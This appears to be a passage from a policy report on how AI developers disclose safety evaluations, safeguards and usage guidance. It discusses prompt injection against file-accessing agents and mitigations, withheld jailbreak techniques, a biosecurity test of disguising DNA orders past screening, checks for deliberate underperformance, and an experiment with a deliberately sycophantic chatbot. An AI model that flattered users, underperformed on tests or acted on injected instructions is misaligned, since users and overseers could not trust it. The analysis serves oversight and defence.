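The case for publishing headline results is strong. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, criminals learned that the model was good at hacking, but they could have found that out by trying it. Hospitals and banks needed the warning to prepare. Publishing thresholds is even safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out a core biology threshold that reflects an emerging industry consensus, so a company would struggle to argue that its own threshold must stay secret.

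For the other kinds of content, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. The public sees an outline of the method, a harmless sample question, the study's limitations and a description of any human participants' expertise. Trusted readers, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, can see detailed methods and full threat models. Only the developer and the few others who need them can see specific vulnerabilities and private test questions. An expert outside the trusted group can therefore learn that a provider tested laboratory troubleshooting, but might not discover that the provider left out a more important step in the attack.

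Experts disagree most about how much to publish on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. The Forum puts the details in the middle tier, but says that many experts wanted them to be public. It suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. STREAM asks for much more, including resource limits and, where possible, sample prompts.

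Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests distinguishing between two kinds of information that could help attackers. Most attackers already know that a model does better with a search tool or several attempts, so withholding such methods barely slows them and deprives experts of useful information. There is a stronger case for withholding a new way of getting past the safeguards, because it could help many attackers who would not have found it themselves.

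Providers should also publish some details of their safeguards and withhold others. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it also released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, and admitted that releasing the detector would help adversaries evade it. Anyone with a copy could rewrite a passage until the detector missed it. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping its filters private while disclosing what kinds of safeguards it uses and how long testers spent attacking them. Outsiders then have to judge the safeguards mainly by how often attacks succeed.

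An unpatched flaw is the clearest case for secrecy. The Forum would keep it private until the developer fixes it or a set time passes, such as 12 months. Without a time limit, the developer could keep the flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

The Forum also lets test results affect what a provider publishes. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the public may learn only the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when a provider claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Both rules make sense, but together they give the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Also, if a provider names its models only when the results are reassuring, attackers can infer that an unnamed model may be worth trying. The provider would avoid this by deciding what to publish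 before running the test.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private, so thieves and spy agencies would pay a great deal for a way to break it.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to Anthropic (2026). Officials then told the public before the companies did. On December 2, three US cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, also urged operators of the government's most sensitive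 networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also backed a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that:

- researchers at the two companies made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models;
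- the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- the US government's post-quantum standards are not affected, and there is no immediate threat to the public;
- both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

They did not name the algorithms. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

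According to The Record, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. That is better than the companies' word alone, but the public must still trust an agency whose evidence is also secret.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, this division was sensible. A fix already exists but will take years to reach everyone. Defenders can start switching to it without knowing how the attacks work, while an attacker needs the method. But the secrecy may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that other countries have research labs too. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

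Withholding the names also has drawbacks. A bank can't tell from the statement which of its systems to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that many websites use, but didn't say which ones the discoveries affect. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and investors had to rely on a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

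Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave criminals little to exploit.

Outsiders could also check the July results, whereas in December the public had no code or proof. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. For a subtler result like the one on AES, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

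If the companies could already carry out the attack in practice, they could have proved their claim without revealing the method. An independent cryptographer would create a new secret key, and the company would recover it. The cryptographer would learn which algorithm was weak, but not how the attack worked. However, the lack of an immediate threat suggests that the companies may not be able to carry out the attack.

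### When "security" hides embarrassment

When a provider says it removed information for security reasons, readers usually can't check that claim without seeing the information. McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the asbestos industry promoted its products as harmless although its own research showed otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that AI companies' public documents rarely show whether they softened or withheld bad findings.

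One way to test a provider's security excuse for withholding information is to ask what an attacker could do with it. An attacker could use a working jailbreak, so a provider can plausibly withhold one for security reasons. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a test had only 20 questions, that staff had two days to consider the results, or that two of them disagreed with the conclusion. Those facts may be embarrassing, but security isn't a plausible reason to withhold them.

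A serious weakness in a model's safeguards is both embarrassing and dangerous to disclose. The Forum would let only trusted readers know that a model can be exploited, even when the report names neither the model nor the method. This seems too cautious, because attackers already assume that models have weaknesses, and the public may have no other sign of a problem. OpenAI's card for Astra is a better example. It reports how often outside testers' attacks succeeded but doesn't explain how to repeat them.

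Secrecy can also be good publicity, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how powerful it is. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intent behind GPT-2's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A provider should therefore have to give evidence when it claims a model is dangerous, just as it should when it claims a model is safe.

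### How to redact a report

Providers can withhold dangerous details and still show readers how much is missing and why. They should mark every redaction where it occurs, because readers may think they have seen all the evidence if a paragraph is silently deleted. STREAM's sample of a hazardous test question hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but gives the approximate length of the longer missing passages and places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist can still tell what kind of task it is and how demanding the test was.

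A provider should also give a specific reason for each redaction. "Security" is too vague, but the provider can say that a passage describes a flaw it has not yet fixed. It should label trade secrets separately, so that readers know whether it is protecting the public or its own business. Setting a date to review each redaction would keep it from staying in place after the reason no longer applies.

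The provider should keep the unredacted original, as California's SB 53 already requires for the documents it covers. It can also publish a hash of the original, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one letter gives a different hash, so an assessor who sees the original a year later can check that nobody has altered it. The provider should add a long random string to the original before calculating the hash. Otherwise, if the published version leaves out only a name, an attacker could try likely names until one produced the published hash.

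Finally, someone independent should read the withheld passages. Under STREAM, a provider loses no marks for leaving out hazardous details if it supplies a statement from an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. This option covers ways around safeguards, sensitive elicitation methods, and anything else the provider reasonably believes should not be public.

McCaslin and colleagues also show how much a provider can report without revealing a method. In one of their invented examples, testers used 47 jailbreak techniques that a team had developed over six weeks and 240 hours of work. Readers learn how much effort went into the testing, but not what the techniques were or whether they were any good. The independent party needs to judge their quality. It should report whether the hidden details support the provider's conclusion and whether every redaction was necessary,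 and it should be free to answer no to either question. Saying only that it "reviewed the confidential material" would not help much.

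## Whether usage guidance reaches people and changes what they do

Advice on using a model safely rarely contains anything a rival or an attacker would want, so people on all sides of the disclosure debate think providers should publish it. They disagree about what it achieves. Some think that people who know a model's weaknesses will work around them, while others suspect that a warning mainly gives the provider a defense when something goes wrong.

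Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives customers detailed advice on using an agent that can read and change their files. It also states that they remain responsible for everything the agent does for them, including purchases, messages and tasks that run while they are away.

### What useful guidance contains

Suppose a law firm wants an agent to sort incoming contracts and email summaries to its lawyers. Usage guidance helps the firm if it addresses choices the firm has to make.

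| Content | Example | What the firm can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended uses | Sorting and summarizing contracts in English | Decide whether the agent suits the job |
| Uses to avoid | Deciding whether a contract is valid | Leave that to a lawyer |
| Known failures, with rates | Misses a termination clause in 4 of every 100 contracts | Estimate how many mistakes to expect |
| Test conditions | 500 typed contracts of under 50 pages, no scans | Run its own test on scanned contracts |
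| Human checks | A lawyer compares dates and sums with the original | Assign the work and budget for it |
| Permissions to grant | Read one folder; send email only within the firm | Set up the agent's account |
| What to monitor | Attempts to open other folders or write to outside addresses | Decide what should trigger an alarm |

If the firm handles 300 contracts a month, a 4% failure rate means about 12 missed clauses. If a lawyer's check catches three-quarters of them, three get through, and the firm can decide whether that is acceptable. It can't do this calculation from a warning that the agent "can make mistakes". The firm also needs to know the test conditions, because the rate may be much higher for scanned documents.

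Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that known weaknesses are perhaps the most useful part of a system card for companies adopting AI. A company that knows a model is inaccurate or out of date on some topic can have a person check those answers before anyone acts on them.

A usage policy, by contrast, lists forbidden uses, such as making weapons or harassing people, and the provider can suspend customers who break it. The law firm could follow the whole policy and still send a client's contract to the wrong person. Even a statement of intended uses, which California's SB 53 requires, covers only the first row of the table.

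### Three providers on an agent with access to company files

A company that wants an agent to work with its files could use a finished product, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork or OpenAI's workspace agents, or download DeepSeek's V4 model and build the agent itself. This table compares Anthropic's Cowork guidance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* and *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), and DeepSeek's V4 model card (2026).

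| Question | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT workspace agents | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which files should the agent reach? | A dedicated folder, with backups of important files; preferably no financial documents, passwords or personal records | Only what it needs, preferably through a service account (one that belongs to a program, not a person) | No advice |
| When should a person approve its actions? | When it handles sensitive files, uses a new tool or does something hard to undo | By default, whenever it changes something in a connected app | No advice |
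| What should people monitor? | Unexpected files or websites; tasks that grow beyond the request | Failed runs and connections, changes to agents, patterns of use | No advice |
| What can the safeguards miss? | Deletions the agent makes by clicking on the screen | Confidential data that comes back from a permitted search | No advice |
| How often do things go wrong? | The chance of an attack is "non-zero" | No figure | No figure |

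Anthropic's explanation of prompt injection is its most useful advice for downstream developers. An attack generally needs an agent that can both read outside material and do something harmful. A developer can therefore use two agents, one that reads web pages but cannot change anything and another that edits company files but does not see outside material. The separation fails if the first agent passes everything it reads to the second.

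*Safety in building agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, suggests limiting what agents pass to one another. For example, an agent that reads invoices can pass on only fixed fields, such as the date and the amount, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. OpenAI also advises developers never to put outside text into their own instructions, because the model gives those priority over what users write.

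OpenAI's warning about shared accounts is just as practical. If an employee connects an agent to their own email account and then shares the agent in a Slack channel, colleagues may be able to read the employee's data or act in the employee's name. A company can prevent this by connecting the agent to a service account with narrow permissions instead.

In its one sentence on intended uses, the DeepSeek card describes V4 as suitable for everyday use, such as answering questions and general agent tasks. Under acceptable use, the card refers customers of DeepSeek's own service to that service's terms, and people who download the weights to the MIT License, which allows almost any use. The card's headings are much like those in the EU's Model Documentation Form, so a provider can evidently fill in such a form without giving any practical advice. DeepSeek doesn't control the software that other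 people build around V4, but those people have more to decide than Cowork's customers do, because they have to design the approval steps, file limits and logs themselves.

The main weakness of Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance is that it gives no failure rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports them, but a company setting up a workspace agent has to find that card and work out for itself how far the results apply.

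The two providers also give conflicting advice about supervision. OpenAI tells developers to have users confirm every operation, even when the agent is only reading something. Anthropic tells Cowork users to watch for unusual patterns rather than expect to check every command. Anthropic's advice is more realistic for a task with hundreds of steps. But as Anthropic acknowledges, an agent that reads malicious instructions could act on them before the user notices.

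### What gets lost on the way to the user

Canada's code requires developers to give guidance to the businesses that build on or run their models, and those businesses then decide what to tell everyone else.

A model may pass through several companies before anyone uses it. NVIDIA began offering DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own service in April 2026. It described the model as well suited to advanced reasoning, complex problem-solving and business assistants, a more ambitious list than the one in DeepSeek's card. It also told customers they were responsible for using the model legally. In August, NVIDIA replaced the preview model with a newer V4-Pro. A developer who builds on the August model but relies on DeepSeek's April card may be reading about the wrong version.

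Many developers start from someone else's modified copy of a model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that the model cards for such copies often extend the original model's card. The original warnings carry over but may no longer be accurate, because further training can change what a model does.

Other copies have no documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the roughly 2 million models on Hugging Face have a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Cards are more common among popular models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports that 993 of the top 1,000 have one, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description and enough detail for that study.

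A model card may not cover the model's weaknesses. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Only 8% of the sections describing a model's uses discussed uses to avoid.

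These figures predate most of today's generative models. In a small check from November 2026, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. This may not be an improvement, because the check counted any card that covered at least one of these subjects, while Liang and colleagues counted limitations separately.

Organizations sometimes add information that the provider couldn't have known. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* directs staff and students to the college's own rules on sensitive data and suggests consulting the data's owner when appropriate. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* lists student records among the files at risk and warns that people may not understand how much access they are granting.

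Rewritten guidance can also come to differ from the original. Syracuse warns that Cowork could process sensitive files with no audit trail. Anthropic's current page describes ways for organizations to record Cowork activity, so either the warning is out of date or the university's subscription doesn't include those tools. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want providers to put more of this information in a form software can read. Hosts and employers could then update their own pages automatically when a provider changes a warning.

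### Do developers use model documentation?

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this question with real models. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee on their team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models as a control group.

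The results differed between two batches of models. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Average downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval: 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they uploaded the second batch only a week later, so its three-week period also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches.

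Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that people used the models more safely. Some readers of a good card should decide not to download the model because they learn it's wrong for their purpose. Liang and colleagues didn't measure whether developers read the new cards or changed their products.

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested how people use a document they have been given. They gave 235 people information about two imaginary AI systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes faces and a car park camera that reads license plates. Each person received a short card about one system and a full report about the other, and wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

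| Group | People | Email score: report | Email score: card | Time: report | Time: card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public using the card scored higher than experts using the report. Some participants found the card too simple for a complicated decision, so a provider would still need to link it to the full evidence.

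Emails scored higher if they made specific arguments about risks, benefits, data and precautions, which are the subjects the card covers. The scoring didn't assess whether people were right to support or oppose the system. The experiment shows that a short card helps people use information in an argument, but not that it helps them make safer choices.

*RiskRAG* (2025) describes a smaller study of 50 AI developers, who had to ask a manager for approval to use a model for a particular task. They rated risk reports written for that task above the risk sections of ordinary model cards on every measure. This result supports writing guidance for specific tasks, although the participants judged the reports without running the models. In both studies, people also had a reason to read because their assigned task depended on it.

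### Do warnings change behavior?

Most users will never open a model card, but they may see a warning on the screen. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behavior as reasonable.

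The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no label or one of three banners, which stayed on screen throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong. The strongest added that this tendency to agree had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But no banner reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

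People who saw the strongest warning rated the AI's moral trustworthiness 0.16 standard deviations lower than people who saw no label. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter to them. The interval includes a fall of that size, so the warning may have helped a little. Even a fall of 0.15 would be small, putting the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of those who didn't.

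Everyone in this experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot. In earlier experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, people who used a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair a conflict than people who used one that didn't flatter. The evidence for changing the chatbot's behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence for labeling it.

Warnings about wrong answers have mixed results too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people used AI advice on logic questions from a law school entrance test and on estimating quantities in pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance (accepting wrong answers) in at least some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate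 reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones). Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

A warning can reduce overreliance without helping. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone would get 60 right. Someone who accepts every answer scores 80. A general warning makes them redo 10 questions at random. The AI had 8 of those right and they get 6, so their score falls to 78, even though they accept fewer wrong answers. If guidance could direct them to 10 questions the AI got wrong, redoing those would raise their score to 86.

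Real guidance won't be that precise, but it can identify the kinds of questions a model often gets wrong. In another experiment in the same paper, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

### Information that fits a decision

Governments have long required disclosure about food, loans, cars and pollution. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many of these schemes in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure works best when it fits into a decision people already make, at the time and place they make it. Companies must then notice that customers are behaving differently and have a reason to improve.

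In Los Angeles County, restaurants have displayed letter grades from hygiene inspections since 1998. People see the grade while they are deciding where to eat, and can go elsewhere if they don't like it. An owner who loses customers has a reason to clean the kitchen. By contrast, when the US government issued the color-coded terrorism alerts it introduced in 2002, people learned that the danger had risen but not what to do.

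Even the restaurant grades' effect on health is disputed. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began probably explained the apparent improvement. People can pay attention to a disclosure without it producing the benefit that justified it.

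A system card can help a developer choose a model if it gives failure rates that can be compared across models. It doesn't address the decisions facing an office worker whose employer chose the model months ago, such as which folder to connect, whether to approve a payment and whether to forward a summary without checking it.

Guidance for users should therefore appear at those points. For example, before a user connects a folder, an agent could tell them that it contains payroll records instead of just asking for access. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users one tip that fits a decision well, which is to use logged-out mode when an agent's task, such as researching a vacation, doesn't require signing in to anything. It also advises them to check the details before confirming an action. But users who see dozens of confirmation requests a day may start approving them out of habit, so providers should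 reserve them for actions with serious consequences.

### What would show that guidance works

A provider could run a randomized trial to test whether new guidance changes what customers do. It would give a group of new customers the same agent, half with the usual instructions and half with the new guidance. It would then record which files they connected, which approval settings they chose, how many unauthorized actions or data leaks followed, and how much useful work got done.

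Usage guidance works if it reduces harmful incidents without an equal or greater loss of useful work. For a chatbot that answers questions, this means people reject more of its wrong answers and still accept about as many right ones. It isn't enough for people to remember the warning, trust the model less or say they plan to be careful.

Such trials need many people because serious mistakes are uncommon. Suppose 5% of customers suffer a data leak during the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, the provider would need about 900 customers in each group, or about 6,700 to detect a fall to 4%. A provider with millions of customers could run trials of this size, but few university researchers could.

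A trial could include another group that receives no guidance but has safer, more restrictive settings on by default. The provider could then compare how much harm the guidance and the settings each prevented, and how much work users lost because of each.

### When a built-in restriction does better

A built-in restriction protects people who never read the guidance. It works best when the provider or developer can identify a dangerous action in advance and most users don't need to take it. Guidance is more useful when the right choice depends on facts only the user knows.

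| Risk | Better first step | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent emails company data to an attacker | Limit recipients to the company's own addresses | Software can check every address |
| An agent permanently deletes a file | Require approval, and keep backups | The loss may be impossible to undo |
| An agent reads confidential records | Guidance on which folders to connect, followed by a technical limit | The company knows which records are sensitive |
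| A chatbot flatters someone in a dispute | Change how the model behaves | The labels tested had little or no effect on the person's judgment |
| A model misses a clause in a contract | Guidance with failure rates, and a human check | No filter reliably identifies every mistake |

OpenAI already lets people who build workspace agents set some of these limits, such as allowing an agent to email only addresses at one company or read only one document. But a rule against searching email for the word "confidential" won't stop a different search from returning a message that contains the word. A developer who doesn't know this may believe the data is safe, so the restriction needs its own guidance.

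Restrictions can also prevent legitimate work, and people then switch them off. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of a guide to permissions in the ChatGPT desktop app, recommends that users start in a mode that lets the model work in one workspace and makes it ask before going further. "Full access", which lets the model change any file and use the internet without approval, doesn't appear in the menu until the user enables it in the settings, with a warning about data loss and leaks. For Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, OpenAI's *Permissions* lists an equivalent profile with the word "danger" in its name. In both cases, users see the warning when they are deciding whether to remove the protection.

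In OpenAI's tests, a built-in confirmation policy made Astra less likely to carry out unauthorized transactions but no less likely to leak data. A provider should therefore publish separate results for each kind of harm, with the safeguard on and off. It should also report how many customers turn it off, because even a safeguard that works well in tests protects few people if most customers disable it.

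## Whether outside experts can judge risk from what is published

A system card meets the transparency aim of Canada's voluntary code only if a specialist, such as a virologist or a security engineer, can use it to agree or disagree with the provider's decision to release a model, and give reasons. A specialist who can say only that the card is too vague has not been able to assess the risk.

### Three reports from spring 2025

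*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the comparison shows what the better providers did. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed.

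Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently. All three then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, majority vote, and sent the scores to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score some items differently.

For each test, the researchers recorded whether the report satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each applicable criterion. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA, the benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

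A report combining the best practice of all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 STREAM criteria, eight of them fully. None of the three reports met the other seven, even partly. STREAM lists the information outsiders need for a more meaningful review, so each gap made the tests harder to check.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the missing items, each from a different category of the standard.

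| Category | What all three reports lacked | Why providers may have left it out | What the researchers suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | A sample question from any test | It could reveal hazardous facts or end up in training data | Publish one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study |
| Model elicitation | A full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance | It could help attackers or have commercial value | Show the details to an independent party, who confirms that the work followed good practice |
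| Results interpretation | The results that would have changed the conclusion | Staff prefer to weigh all the evidence together | Publish indicative results in advance, without a promise to be bound by them |

Anthropic came closest to explaining how to interpret its test results. It published a threshold for each test but did not say how many thresholds, or which ones, a model would have to cross before the company changed its assessment of the risk.

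The three reports also included different details about their versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory work. To tell whether a model beats human experts, a reader needs both the experts' scores and the margins of error. Google's report left out the experts' scores, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's left out the margins of error.

### What the missing details concealed

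Reed and colleagues worked through three examples to show how much a small omission can matter.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When researchers added experts' scores from other publications to Google's chart, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) because the experts took a harder version.

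OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on VCT, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick the one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that created the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the limit of what the easier version could measure, so a specialist with only OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement.

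Anthropic described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so a biologist couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, or whether a general answer was enough. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% also has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points in each direction.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which applies a looser standard to the same reports, credits Anthropic's Opus 4 card with a "high level of detail" and more than ten chemical and biological evaluations. Yet Anthropic's best-documented benchmark met fewer than half of STREAM's criteria, so a provider can describe many tests and still leave out much of what an expert needs to check them.

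### What later reports have changed

Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed, and the latest ones support this. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 groups its biology tests by whether they inform the High threshold, at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards, or the Critical threshold above it. Readers can therefore see which conclusion each test was meant to support. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, testing by outsiders, and whether the model deliberately performed badly.

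Outside assessors now publish some of the missing information. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's VCT score of about 61% next to the experts' 21.6%, and links to a technical report on SecureBio's methods and their limitations. In 2025, anyone comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts had to find the experts' scores elsewhere.

By contrast, Vishwarupe and colleagues report that companies' average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was only 40 out of 100, down from the previous year. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models. The index covers many subjects besides safety tests, so a company can improve its biology chapter while its overall score falls.

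Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined the documents for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This was one of the most cooperative releases so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British research center, published their own evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so other researchers couldn't reproduce the results that mattered most for safety.

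### Evaluation Cards and the wider record

Dangerous-capability evaluations are a small part of what providers report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published evaluation scores of every kind and shows what information is missing from each. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

To rerun a test, a researcher needs at least the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the maximum length of its answers. For a test of an agent, the researcher also needs a description of the software around the model, the plan for the test and any limits on it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of these items, and that every result for an agent lacked the plan and the limits.

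In 180 cases, a developer and an outside party both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none.

Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. The researchers found 181 groups of results in which two or more organizations had used the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the tool applies the same 5% cutoff even to benchmarks with few questions. Still, a reader who has only the developer's score can't tell whether another organization would have got a different one.

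The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the project's researchers looked for, or about three of 28 items. This low figure probably reflects gaps in the project's data as well as poor documentation, because many of the items come from an automatic tool that summarizes benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a summary. The project could also miss a setting that a provider mentions only in the text of a system card, because it gathers most of its results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers.

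The findings on rerunning tests are still relevant to risk. If developers seldom record the temperature setting for an ordinary benchmark, even though publishing it wouldn't help an attacker, then security can't be the main reason their documentation is thin.

### From a biology test to a release decision

To assess biological risk, a provider works out who might use the model to cause harm and how. It tests the model for the abilities those people would need and compares the results with a threshold in its safety framework. It then adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The latest releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show how much of this process a specialist can follow from what is published.

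OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and rated it High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has defined High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", in wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

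SecureBio's results give an outside expert independent grounds to agree that the rating should be at least High. The model scored nearly three times as high as experts on virology troubleshooting. Another test asked it to help disguise a DNA order so that a supplier's safety checks would miss it. With its safeguards removed, the model scored 69.8% on that test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

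It is harder to confirm that the model is below Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests in the card:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent new methods in computational biology, and grades both how well they work and how original they are.
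- A test by the company Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

These are sensible subjects to study, but a score on any of them is incomplete evidence of danger. Because the Bio-Probe results are unpublished, the model can't have memorized them, but outsiders can't rerun the test either. Twenty-one results is also a small sample. A biologist might reasonably doubt that success in a simulation means success in a laboratory, or that failure in the simulation means the model is safe.

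OpenAI accepts that the model has dangerous abilities, so the release decision depends mainly on the safeguards. SecureBio tested an early version with the outer filters switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. This version refused 2.1% of the requests for help with disguised DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

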